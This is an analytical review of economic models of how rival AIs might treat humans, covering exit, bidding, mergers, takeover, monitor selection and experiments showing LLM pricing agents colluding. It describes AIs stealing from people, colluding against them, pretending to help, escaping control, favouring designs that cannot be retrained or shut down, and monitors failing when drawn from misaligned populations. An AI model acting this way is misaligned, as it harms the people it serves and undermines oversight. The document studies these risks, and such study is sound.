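People can respond to a theft by moving part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The local AI therefore has a reason to consider a third option besides trading and stealing. It can skim, which means taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people prefer to stay. Its choice depends on four quantities:

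- S is what the AI gets in a period when it steals everything.
- T is what it gets in a period when it skims.
- s is what it gets in each period after people have fled.
- δ is its patience, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value it puts today on getting 1 in the next period.

Thompson assumes that S > T > s. Trading would bring in less than any of the three, because the AI would have to pay, so it never trades. He also assumes that people leave for good after a single theft.

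An AI that always skims gets T now, δT from the next period, δ²T from the one after, and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). An AI that steals gets S once and s in every later period. It therefore prefers to skim if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 10 and T is 6. If flight cuts the AI's later takings, s, to 2, the condition is 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI needs a patience of at least 0.5. If flight cuts them only to 5, the condition is 5δ ≥ 4, and it needs at least 0.8. The patience required therefore depends heavily on what people can take with them. Skills leave with their owners and lower s, while mines and smelters stay behind and keep it high, as in Adam Smith's contrast between owners of capital and owners of land.

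In the model, people can credibly threaten to leave because the rival would not take everything. Thompson suggests that the rival might want less zinc, be more benevolent or have a comparative advantage in stealing. But these are traits of a particular rival, not results of competition, and people could not rely on them if all the neighbouring AIs wanted zinc just as much.

Competition doesn't determine the size of the skim, T, either. Thompson writes of a "market for theft" in which AIs compete by offering to take less, but no AI in his equations makes an offer, and T is assumed. A larger T makes the condition easier to satisfy. If the AI skims 9 instead of 6, with s at 2, it needs a patience of only 0.125, so it would count as restrained while leaving people a tenth of what it could have taken.

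The simple model of rulers and movers limits how much the AI can skim, since people leave once it takes more than the rival's take plus the switching cost. But this limit can be so low that the AI does better by stealing everything at once. With patience at 0.9, S at 10 and s at 2, the AI has to skim at least 2.8 per period to prefer skimming. Suppose the rival is generous and travel is easy, so people leave if the AI takes more than 2.5. Skimming 2.5 forever is worth 25 to the AI, while stealing everything at once is worth 28, even though people then leave. Very easy exit can therefore lead the AI to steal everything, unless people can get their property out first.

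### What exit adds

Thompson next considers a single dominant AI that people cannot leave. If it steals everything, people have less reason to produce, so its later takings fall from S to s. If it taxes them moderately, they keep producing and it collects T every period. The same inequality as before determines whether it holds back. In both cases, a patient AI does so for the same reason as Olson's stationary bandit.

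Thompson says that people are worse off under a single AI than among rivals. But he uses the same symbol for what people lose to a tax and to a skim, and nothing in his equations makes the tax larger. If the AI is patient, his model gives no reason to think that exit improves people's terms.

Exit does make a difference if the AI is impatient. People without an exit lose everything in every period, while those who can move to a rival lose everything once and afterwards lose only the share the rival takes. This refuge is the clearest benefit of having rivals in the model, though it assumes that people who have just lost everything can still travel.

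Exit can also restrain some AIs by lowering s. Suppose that after a theft the AI could produce 2 per period alone with the mines and tools it had taken, and extract another 3 from impoverished people who stayed. Without an exit, s is 5, and the AI needs a patience of 0.8 to hold back. If everyone leaves, s is 2 and it needs only 0.5. The possibility of exit therefore changes the behaviour of AIs whose patience is between 0.5 and 0.8. More patient AIs would hold back anyway, and less patient ones would still steal.

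Exit deters an AI from stealing only if the AI cares enough about what it could take later. In this example, even if flight cut its later takings to zero, the AI would need a patience of at least 0.4 to refrain from stealing. An AI that cared only about the present would steal however many rivals it had. Thompson therefore overstates the protection exit gives in concluding that full predation requires enforcement, exit and patience to fail together.

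He expects AIs to be patient, since a digital mind can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by giving them short-term goals, because these might lead a powerful AI to grab what it can. But patience also depends on whether an AI expects to stay in charge. Suppose an AI has a patience of 0.95, but its rivals have a 50% chance of driving it out before the next period. It should value next period's takings at only 0.475 of their full value, which is too low for restraint even when s is 2. Rivals that give people somewhere to go can therefore also make the local AI act something like a roving bandit.

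Thompson's last and bleakest case comes close to this. An AI gets only one chance to take from people, for example because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. People produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, until the AI pays in advance for more. If a deal is worth 6 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 3, it pays as long as it values the later delivery at half or more of its full worth. When it pays, people get their best possible payoff, better than under an AI that skims or taxes them. This strategy, which is closer to a strike than to exit, works only if everyone stays poor until the AI pays and no AI forces them to work.

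Thompson acknowledges that people lose their exit if they cannot flee, if the AIs collude, or if one AI is far stronger than its rivals. In the model, an AI cannot bring about these conditions by closing a border, making a pact with a neighbour or conquering one. Rulers did all of these things to keep people or punish them, and an AI that could skim more from people with no alternative would have a reason to do the same.

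Thompson suggests that even a dominant AI might gain by limiting itself to a fixed tax or a cap on its share, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. But nobody could hold a dominant AI to its promise. People would have better grounds for trusting it if they could leave when it broke the promise, which is another use for exit that Thompson doesn't develop.

### How high the bidding goes

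Dividing S, T and s by a hundred leaves Thompson's condition unchanged, so his AI treats people just as well when they supply a hundredth of its income as when they supply all of it. He does need T to be larger than s, which he defends by comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, its computing power might be worth more in interstellar engineering. But people also use land and electricity. If the AI could take these over and earn 7 per period by itself, s would be larger than T, and a more patient AI would be more inclined to steal.

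*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026), a preprint from November, focuses on how much an AI can do by itself. In its model, an AI and the human population divide one unit of resources. If people get a share x, the AI works with the remaining 1 − x at full productivity. Without human cooperation, the AI can use everything but is only a fraction θ as productive, where θ is its independence. An AI that doesn't care about people gains from a deal only if 1 − x is larger than θ, so the most it would give them is 1 − θ.

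An AI without rivals may offer people much less than 1 − θ. When two or more AIs want the same human partner, each raises its offer as long as winning is better than losing, until people get the full 1 − θ. This result doesn't depend on how capable the AIs are, because an AI that is a thousand times more capable gains a thousand times as much both from cooperation and from working alone.

Mohseni asks whether this share would leave people as well off as they were before AI. In those days they had all the resources, but AI has since made each unit more productive in their hands. In the formula he uses for calculations, people's payoff depends only on their share multiplied by their productivity, which was 1 before AI. So

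share needed = 1 / productivity

If AI has raised human productivity to 5, people need a share of 0.2. Bidding gives them more than that only while AI independence is below 0.8. The share must also cover the minimum that keeps people productive, including what their institutions and infrastructure need. If that minimum were 0.3, no AI would make a workable offer once its independence passed 0.7.

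The table applies Mohseni's formulas to a productivity of 5 and a minimum productive share of 5%. It assumes that people would keep a fifth of their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed, perhaps because the AIs would take most of their land and energy.

| AI independence | Share from one AI with all the bargaining power | Payoff compared with before AI | Share from competing AIs | Payoff compared with before AI |
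|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 35% | 50% | 145% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 35% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 35% | 10% | 62% |
| 0.99 | No deal | 20% | No deal | 20% |

Competition makes a very large difference when the AIs still need people for half of their output, but none when they need people for only a hundredth of it. Mohseni emphasises this limit, but his results also show how much competition might achieve before the AIs reach it. In his illustrative example, a single AI becomes steadily more independent and better at bargaining. People fall below their old position when its independence is about 0.34, although deals that would benefit both sides remain possible until it reaches 0.67. Rival bidders could keep people above their old position between these two points.

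He also tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. In 62% of them, some deal would leave both sides better off than they would be without each other, but bargaining with a single AI that didn't care about people produced such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. Most of the difference comes from the AI's bargaining power, which competition would reduce.

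The bidding result depends on the generous assumptions that the winning AI keeps its promise and that its rivals bid against it. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or models run by one developer, might bargain as a single party. An AI might also break its promise as it becomes more independent. With an independence of 0.5, it might promise people half of all resources. By the time its independence reached 0.9, no rival would offer more than a tenth, so people would have nowhere better to go if it cut their share. Mohseni finds that people who foresee this may halt AI development, even when both sides would gain from continuing on terms that the AI could guarantee. He recommends building ways to bind AIs to future terms while people can still halt development.

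### Patience and independence together

Thompson's and Mohseni's conditions are closely related. Suppose an AI and the people in its area together produce 1 per period, and people keep a share x. If the AI steals, it gets the whole 1 in that period and afterwards produces θ by itself. Putting S = 1, T = 1 − x and s = θ into Thompson's inequality gives

x ≤ δ(1 − θ)

A perfectly patient AI with independence θ would leave people a share of up to 1 − θ, which is Mohseni's limit. An AI with a patience of 0.8 would leave them at most four-fifths of that. If people needed a share of 0.2, they could get it from the perfectly patient AI until θ reached 0.8, and from the less patient one until θ reached 0.75. As θ approaches 1, the share an AI would leave people approaches zero, regardless of its patience or how many rivals it has.

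Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't rely on human inputs. If it harmed people only as a side effect, for example by polluting, he thinks they might bribe it to stop, but he doesn't say what they would offer. A self-sufficient AI might want something for reasons other than production, though that would be an assumption added to the model.

The two papers also set different standards. Thompson asks whether people can avoid losing everything, and he accepts some very bad outcomes as better than that. He argues that a patient AI that enslaved people would still provide food, healthcare and education if these raised their output. Mohseni asks whether people would be at least as well off as before AI. With an independence of 0.9 in the table, competing AIs leave people with 62% of their former payoff, which meets Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's.

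Mohseni's pessimism would not apply if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what people already have. People would then keep their old position even if bargaining failed and they had no leverage. He thinks this is unlikely for an AI whose goals can always use more resources. Such an AI could outbid people for land and energy without attacking anyone.

An AI that cared about people could also leave them a decent share of resources after it stopped needing them. But Mohseni finds that if the AI wants more resources as it becomes more capable, it would eventually have to care about almost nothing but people to keep leaving them a decent share. Competition between AIs cannot replace that care once human cooperation has lost its value.

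### More people than the AIs need

In Mohseni's bidding result, all of humanity works with one AI, whichever makes the best offer. He gets the opposite result when several identical groups of people can supply what an AI needs. The AI buys from whichever group asks for least, so the groups undercut each other until they all get only their disagreement point, which is what they would have without a deal. This happens even if the AI depends completely on what they supply.

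Mohseni models competition between AIs and competition between people separately, but in practice both would occur at once. Suppose two AIs each need one of three equally skilled groups of people. The group without a partner offers to work for slightly less, the others have to match it, and people's terms fall to the disagreement point. With three AIs and two groups, the AI without a partner raises its offer, and people's share rises towards 1 − θ. The scarcer side gets the better terms, as in the example of three people trading in a line.

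Exit could become a weaker protection long before human work becomes worthless, because an AI that still needs people for half of its output may need only a few of them. Everyone else could be free to move between AIs but find that none would offer them anything to join.

People could avoid undercutting each other if they jointly controlled something the AIs could not get elsewhere. Mohseni's example is computing, including chips and data centres. In one calculation, an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about the elite at all, the elite stays above its pre-AI position until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The rest of the population needs the AI to care a great deal about people when the AI's independence is only 0.5. The gap is this large because Mohseni assumes that the rest bargain less effectively and would lose more in a conflict.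 If they matched the elite in both respects, they would need no care from the AI at 0.5 either. Still, control over chips gives bargaining power to the people who have it, and everyone else would depend on how those people used it.

### Choosing which AIs spread

In the argument so far, the AI holds back because it foresees that people will leave. Exit could also protect people from AIs that lack this foresight, by making some kinds of AI more common than others.

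Mohseni supposes that versions of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned versions give people a share, while misaligned versions keep everything and so grow faster, unless something makes them pay for it. He counts any such loss as a sanction, whether monitors impose it, developers retire the version or customers leave it. Misaligned versions spread if

chance of detection × fraction of resources lost < share that aligned versions give people

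If aligned versions give people 0.2, and a misaligned version loses half of its resources when people detect it, people have to detect more than 40% of misaligned versions. But customers who leave can take away at most what the AI was getting from people. At an independence of 0.8, losing every customer would reduce its output by only a fifth, so people would have to detect every misaligned version just to break even. Above 0.8, customers could not stop the misaligned versions by leaving, though a developer or government that could still shut them down might.

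People may also need an AI's help to judge whether another AI is treating them badly. Mohseni models what happens when the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they monitor. Suppose the monitors would detect 80% of misaligned versions if all the monitors were aligned, and a version loses half of its resources each time it is detected. If aligned versions again give people 0.2, misaligned versions die out when they start as less than half of the population and take over when they start as more than half. He therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population.

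*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao 2026), also a November preprint, studies in much more detail how people choose which AIs replicate. Like Mohseni, Lo and Zhao used AI models to help with the mathematics. In their model, an AI can spend some of its resources on a service to people or put everything into its own growth. People influence which behaviour spreads by rewarding some AIs with money or hardware and by restoring some after a failure.

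If people choose which AIs to support no better than chance, helpful behaviour disappears, even if it makes people richer and better able to support AIs. This is because selfish AIs get the same support without helping. So AIs' dependence on people isn't enough to sustain helpful behaviour unless people direct their support to the AIs that help them.

In ordinary times, evolution favours fully helpful AIs if

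(2 × accuracy − 1) × reward ≥ cost of helping

Here accuracy is the chance that people judge an AI correctly, and the reward and cost are fractions of an AI's normal growth. If the cost of helping is 10% and accuracy is 75%, a reward of 20% is enough. If accuracy is only 55%, the reward has to be 100%. This is the most hopeful result in the three papers, because customers already decide where their money goes and could get much more out of those decisions with better information about how AIs behave.

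Restoring AIs after failures is less effective by itself. Lo and Zhao consider failures that occur in 2% of training cycles, with the same 10% cost of helping. Even if people judged perfectly, AIs would help at most a fifth of the time. People would need to be about 86% accurate to get any help at all. Once AIs could restore themselves about a fifth as well as people could restore them, people would get no help however accurate they were.

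Careful judgement also takes time and money, and if everyone benefits equally from better AIs, each person does best by leaving the work to others. In the model, the number of careful people then grows more slowly than the number of careless ones, and careful people eventually disappear. This describes consumers poorly, since they can change their habits in weeks, but they do have an incentive to leave the work to others. Buchanan's argument that mobile people protect their neighbours works best for harms that fall on the people who can move. Someone who leaves an AI that serves her well but harms strangers bears the burden of switching herself, while most of the benefit goes to others.

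Punishing AIs more severely does not always help. Lo and Zhao give an example in which people misjudge 10% of AIs, and helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Genuinely helpful AIs do best only if the penalty for apparent selfishness cuts an AI's growth by about 12% to 56%. Openly selfish AIs do better if the penalty is weaker, and if it is stronger, helpful AIs lose so much growth from false accusations that pretenders overtake them. Users who abandoned an AI at the first bad rumour could cause the same problem.

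The paper presents these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The AIs in its model don't plan ahead or try to influence the people judging them, though a more capable AI might do both. The model also gives people a protection that does not depend on good judgement. If AIs cannot recover from failures without human help, they cannot drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers collapse as the people who restore them become scarce. That protection disappears once AIs can repair themselves well enough to keep growing.

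## Would rival AIs compete for humans or combine against them?

Mohseni's competing AIs raise their offers to people because they never agree with each other to stop. Since at least 2008, writers on AI have argued, mostly in essays and forum posts, about whether real AIs would behave that way. With no superintelligent AIs to observe, these writers rely on human precedents and on assumptions about what such AIs could do.

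### AIs that inform on each other

The science fiction writer David Brin expects that people will soon be too slow to notice when an AI cheats or lies, but that other AIs will be fast enough. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), he therefore proposes making AIs compete and report on each other. Similarly, a defendant who can't follow the prosecution's legal arguments hires a lawyer to rebut them.

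The plan requires AIs to be separate individuals. If an AI's inspector is a copy of it, or shares its profits, the inspector has little reason to report it. Brin therefore wants each AI to have a lasting identity and a home at a physical address, so that everyone knows which AI to hold responsible.

Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that AIs may find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely, and thinks competition soon breaks down unless someone regulates it. He hopes AIs will choose to maintain both their separation and regulated competition, because open and competitive societies have been far more inventive than rigid hierarchies.

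Even if Brin is right, this mainly gives AIs a reason to check each other, which they could do through their own courts and markets without any human members. The Foresight Institute quotes a reply to an earlier piece by Brin in which Michael Anissimov objected that many possible minds would not care whether people invited them to join in. But Brin's plan doesn't need AIs to care as long as people control the rewards. An AI with no interest in human welfare might still report a rival if the people who own the computers gave it more computing power in return.

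### One law for everyone

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about AIs' values and more about their laws. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares people in a world of far more capable AIs to someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has no skills to sell, so she mostly wants a country whose inhabitants will respect her property. If AIs applied the same laws to people as to each other, people could live comfortably on their savings in an enormously rich economy.

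This protection would work even if nobody left, because AIs would respect human property to keep their own safe. Hanson adds in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people have long used trade, contracts and treaties to live peacefully with strangers whose values they didn't share.

Even selfish AIs that keep the law among themselves might not make an exception for robbing humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives two reasons. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked in a smaller conflict. First, anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit most of the group before somebody reports the plot, and each approach to a new recruit is risky. Second, a successful robbery would show that robbing minorities works, so many of the robbers would have to fear being next. Three AIs that held most of the power could overcome these obstacles much more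 easily than thousands could.

The same post identifies a serious weakness. If the line between people and AIs is obvious, each AI can guess that the others will treat people as a special case. AIs plotting to rob people then hardly need to recruit others, and robbing people sets no precedent for robbing AIs. The post suggests blurring the line with many kinds of AIs and mixtures of human and machine, and warns against giving people and AIs different laws.

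The line between people and AIs may be hard to blur, because people think slowly, need food and can't copy themselves. A strong system of property law can also exclude some people completely. South Carolina's colonists respected each other's property for generations, while their law treated the people they enslaved as property.

### Merging instead of trading

Hanson's argument depends on AIs needing law to keep the peace among themselves. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested that they might do better to merge, by building a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. They can also merge, but then they have more trouble getting managers and staff to serve the company's interests. Two AIs that merged might avoid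 most of that trouble.

Suppose one AI wants paperclips and a slightly weaker one wants staples. They could hand everything to a successor that weights the two goals 55 to 45 and then shut themselves down. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* concludes that AIs able to merge in this way would have no reason to use laws among themselves, so trying to preserve human law into the AI era would probably be futile. A complete merger would also end protection by exit, since people would face a single dominant AI.

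The ability to merge could even favour AIs that people can't control. If people can shut down or alter one partner, the other risks merging into a successor that they might also shut down or alter. An AI that accepts human correction might therefore find no partners and lose ground to AIs that don't accept correction.

All this depends on AIs being able to verify each other's promises. Today's AIs can't merge in this way, and their inner workings consist of billions of numbers that nobody can reliably interpret. An AI that could prove its honesty might also be able to fake the proof. Two AIs could reduce the need for proof by building the successor together and gradually transferring their resources to it. But they would first have to agree on their shares, and each would gain by exaggerating its strength. Easy merging is plausible for AIs far more advanced than today's, but not for the first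 AIs that people might have to bargain with.

### When the rival makes a better offer

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could exclude people without reading each other's code. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person.) The argument requires only that AIs communicate with each other much faster, and in more detail, than with people.

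The post imagines a tribe visited by two industrial nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. Her offer is good, but the two nations meet many times before she next sees either of them. Her plan leaks while they haggle over other matters, and the nation she meant to trap makes its rival a better offer than she can.

An example shows why the rival can often outbid people. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing 100 units of resources, including everything people own. People offer to side with A if they can keep 10. With their help, A has a 90% chance of winning everything but would lose 20 units in the fight, so it can expect 90 − 20 − 10 = 60. B can expect at most 10 from the fight, so both AIs would do better if B gave A 75 and kept 25. People would then get nothing, even though their help would have been almost decisive, because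 A would have used their offer to get a better deal from B.

The result changes if A can't trust B. If there is an even chance that B will cheat and leave A with only 30, B's offer is worth 52.5 on average, and A should side with people. So strong parties benefit from excluding a weak outsider only if they can rely on each other to some extent. They can do this without merging, as the German states at Carlsbad did through a joint assembly and a commission of inquiry.

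### Peoples divided between empires

Europe's colonial powers fought each other for centuries, but they also made agreements about other people's land. In 1884 and 1885 their diplomats met in Berlin to settle rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. In 1900 troops from eight powers together captured Beijing. Two of those powers, Russia and Japan, were at war four years later. African and Chinese officials could not rely on the rules these powers followed among themselves for protection.

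Rivalry between empires did help some peoples, including the Native nations that dealt with both France and Britain before 1763. Ethiopia bought weapons from several European countries and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. The same year, Britain and France agreed to keep the centre of Siam independent as a buffer between their colonies, although over the years each took Siamese territory at the edges. These countries could fight, or were useful to both rivals as independent states.

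The colonial comparison is therefore strong evidence that enemies can cooperate against a third party, but weaker evidence that they always will. People could also be worse off among superintelligent AIs than colonised peoples were under empires, because empires needed local farmers, porters and soldiers, while a highly independent AI might need hardly anyone.

### Designing against collusion

Eric Drexler, who has long argued for using AIs to check each other, thinks other writers assume collusion too readily. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he says collusion is easier when the AIs are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and can succeed even if some refuse to join.

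People who build AI systems can often choose conditions that make it harder for AIs to combine against humans. They can use a variety of AIs, with some proposing plans and others looking for faults. They can also restrict the messages that pass between them, and handle each question separately so that no AI can later reward another's silence. Variety matters for the same reason that a heretic was safer among rulers who disagreed about doctrine. Critics that are all copies of one AI are likely to keep quiet about the same plans.

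The standard reply to Drexler is that if much smarter AIs could all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way that their designers hadn't thought of. That is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show that collusion is inevitable under every arrangement, and Drexler's argument requires only that some arrangements prevent it.

Drexler's argument is much stronger for AIs that answer questions inside a system people have designed than for AIs that own property and communicate freely. Protection by exit would mostly involve the second kind, and a few powerful AIs that deal with each other every day would meet most of his conditions for easy collusion. People could still use well-designed groups of AIs as advisers to help them detect a pact or judge an offer.

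### Allies, copies and runaway leaders

Some of the rival AIs might care about people. A reply to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that partly aligned AIs would naturally form a coalition around their shared, partial concern for humanity, and that the misaligned AIs would then have to form their own, like the Axis powers in the Second World War.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect people to be safer among many AIs. Their draft is about what they call the polarity problem, the question of how likely a single AI is to end up in control. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on people's side, and people may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But the friendly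 tenth can achieve little if the rest combine. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that people could become civilian casualties of wars between AIs.

The friendly tenth may not exist either. AI companies use similar training methods and data, so one flaw could make all their systems misaligned in the same way. People could then choose among AIs, but the AIs would have the same values and would probably treat them in much the same way.

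One AI could also outgrow the rest. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading AI wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than its head start plus the time its rival needs to prepare a defence. In one of their examples, the leader has a head start of about 15 days (the unit is arbitrary) and needs about 30 to prepare an attack, while the rival needs about 3 to prepare a defence. The leader has about a 0.3% chance of winning. If its head start is 60 days and it needs 6 to prepare an attack, it is almost certain to win.

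Beren, a blogger writing in January 2026, calls a world with one supreme AI "monotheistic" and a world of many AIs "polytheistic", and leans towards expecting the second. Training a new model can take three to six months, so an AI with a short lead could improve itself only a few times before its rivals caught up. The others could also ally against it, as players of strategy games do when one of them gets too strong. A world of many AIs would give people time to learn from mistakes with early AIs and do better with later ones, which a single misaligned AI in control would probably never allow.

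However, alliances among AIs protect the AIs. Beren suggests in a footnote that the obvious way for AIs to end a stalemate is to divide the universe in proportion to their power. That division would leave people very little.

### What people would still have to offer

In all these arguments, people do better if they have something that AIs want and can't easily get elsewhere. Human labour loses its value as AIs become more independent. Control of computing should stay valuable for longer, since AIs can't run without chips and electricity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. This would make it harder for one government or AI to control all of them. Most people would still depend on how their governments used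 the control they had.

Property titles are valuable only while others respect them. An AI's title to a mine, for example, is worth a lot if courts and police will defend it, but nothing if a rival can occupy the mine. A reader of another Hanson post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, objected that property ownership is just a social convention.

But the strong can find conventions useful too. Two evenly matched AIs that want to avoid a war need a way to decide who gets which mine, and existing property titles provide one. They might buy mines from people rather than weaken a convention that keeps the peace between them, much as Hanson hopes. They might instead agree to respect only the titles that AIs hold.

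Votes and legal authority can give an AI lawful control of a power grid or an army. They are most valuable while AIs still need permission, and people can use up much of that value in a single decision, because once an AI runs the grid, officials have to regain control of it before they can offer it to a rival.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose this leverage without any AI attacking them. Governments have had to serve citizens partly because they needed citizens' taxes and work, including work as soldiers and police. A government that is funded by taxes on AI companies and uses AIs to keep order can more safely ignore its citizens, even if they still vote. Some states funded by oil are already in a similar position. Norway shows that such a state can still treat its people well, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil.

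If Kulveit and colleagues are right, exit and voice would weaken together. Hirschman's idea that people who can't leave will protest more assumes that the government still needs something from them. A government that needs nothing from them won't mind if they emigrate, and a strike won't do it much harm.

### Promises that outlast the need for them

Suppose an AI needs people's help against a rival and offers them excellent terms. Once it has won, it no longer needs their help, and they have no rival to turn to. People who foresee this should refuse to help unless the AI gives them something in advance that it can't take back, or somehow binds itself to its promise.

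*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, argues that under present law people and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other. It proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides can gain from a long series of small exchanges. Many small exchanges are safer than one large one because an AI that cheats in one gains little and loses those that would have followed.

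This works less well if both sides know when the series will end. The AI has nothing to lose by refusing to pay for the last exchange, so people won't take part in it. The exchange before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. People often cooperate anyway, partly because nobody is sure which exchange will be the last. But an AI that is becoming more independent may be able to predict when the series will end much better than they can.

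Reputation may not help people much either. An AI that breaks its word to people could still keep its word to other AIs, and those AIs might care only about that. Colonial powers could break treaties with Native nations and still find European allies.

People are safer if a rival AI survives, because they can switch to it if the first AI breaks its promise. They should therefore help an AI avoid defeat but not help it win outright. The Iroquois did something like this when they kept ties to both France and Britain. Eight billion people would find this policy difficult to follow, since an AI close to victory could offer some of them a fortune to join it.

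### Countries between the United States and China

Governments may face the promise problem before individuals do. According to a 2026 essay from Forethought, American companies are likely to build superintelligent AI, which could leave the United States with, say, 99% of world output. The essay discusses how middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could avoid being left at America's mercy. For now, the United States needs these countries in its competition with China, particularly for chips and chipmaking machines.

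Forethought proposes that they trade this help for guaranteed access to the best American AI, and prepare to side with China if the United States refuses. Access might be enough to keep them prosperous, because companies need factories, workers and expertise to get value from AI, and most of these are outside the United States.

But the United States could accept the chips and then cut off access once superintelligent AI had made it strong enough to do without allies. One proposed remedy is a kill switch that would let the allies destroy American data centres if that happened. Another is to build the AI so that it refuses to help crush other countries, whoever gives the order. The refusal would be fully binding only if Americans could not retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off, which would mean giving the AI a great deal of military and political power. The allies would also find it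 very hard to check whether the refusal was binding, a task Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

The middle powers' leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead, so Forethought urges them to start pressing for guarantees now. That advice seems right, but acting early has risks. If Japan threatens to sell its chipmaking equipment to China, the United States may hurry to build its own, and Japan could lose American military protection. The threat also has to be credible, and it may not be if China would offer Japan worse terms than the United States does.

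The middle powers would also have to act together. If South Korea held back chips to get better terms and Taiwan kept selling them, South Korea would lose sales and gain little. The middle powers could undercut each other, like the groups of people in Mohseni's model.

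## Experiments on collusion and persuasion by AI agents

Economists can test whether rival AIs stop competing by having today's programs set prices against each other and checking whether customers get a good deal. Other researchers have measured how well AI changes people's minds, which matters because a system might talk people out of leaving. Nobody can yet observe superintelligent AIs competing for people.

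### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two shops each earn 10 a week when both charge a high price, and 6 when both charge a competitive one. A shop that undercuts the other earns 14 for one week. Then the other shop cuts its price too, and both earn 6 from then on. A shop with patience δ prefers to keep its price high if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 0.5. Each shop only has to expect that a price cut will start a price war, so the shops never have to speak to each other.

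The condition for collusion has the same form as Thompson's condition for an AI that skims instead of stealing, with the high price in place of the skim. Patience therefore makes a single AI less likely to rob people outright, but it makes two AIs more likely to keep offering them poor terms.

### Programs that learned by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that very simple programs can learn this. Their sellers used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only what it and its rival had charged in the previous round. It kept a score for every price it might charge after every possible pair of previous prices, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each round it updated one of them:

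new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next)

Here α is the weight on new experience, which was 0.15 in the main experiment. The programs first picked prices at random and gradually settled on the ones with the best scores. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate.

Two programs earned about 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make above the competitive level. Three programs earned 64% of it, and four earned 56%.

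To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs that gave much less weight to future profits, with a δ of 0.35, reached only 16% on the scale.

However, the programs learned extremely slowly, needing about 850,000 rounds with typical settings to reach stable behavior. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of this research, argues that Q-learning learns collusion too slowly to matter to a real firm, and objects that the competitors all have to use the same algorithm.

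### Language models as sellers

Language models have already learned a great deal from text, so they don't need those 850,000 rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest colluding or mention that the competitor was a computer.

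Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions tested. One version reminded the agent that a lower price usually sells more. The other just repeated the importance of profit, and it led to higher prices than the first and profits close to a monopolist's. A company could therefore make its agent charge more with wording that looks harmless.

The agents wrote down plans after each round, and most of the sentences that mentioned price wars were about avoiding them. But a program's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the experiment, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so trying to avoid price wars was probably part of why the agents' prices were high. The August 2026 version of the paper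 reports that the main results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2 and when firms use different kinds of pricing agents.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied which differences between AI sellers bring prices down. Most of their agents used DeepSeek's R1. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to consider profits.

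| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |

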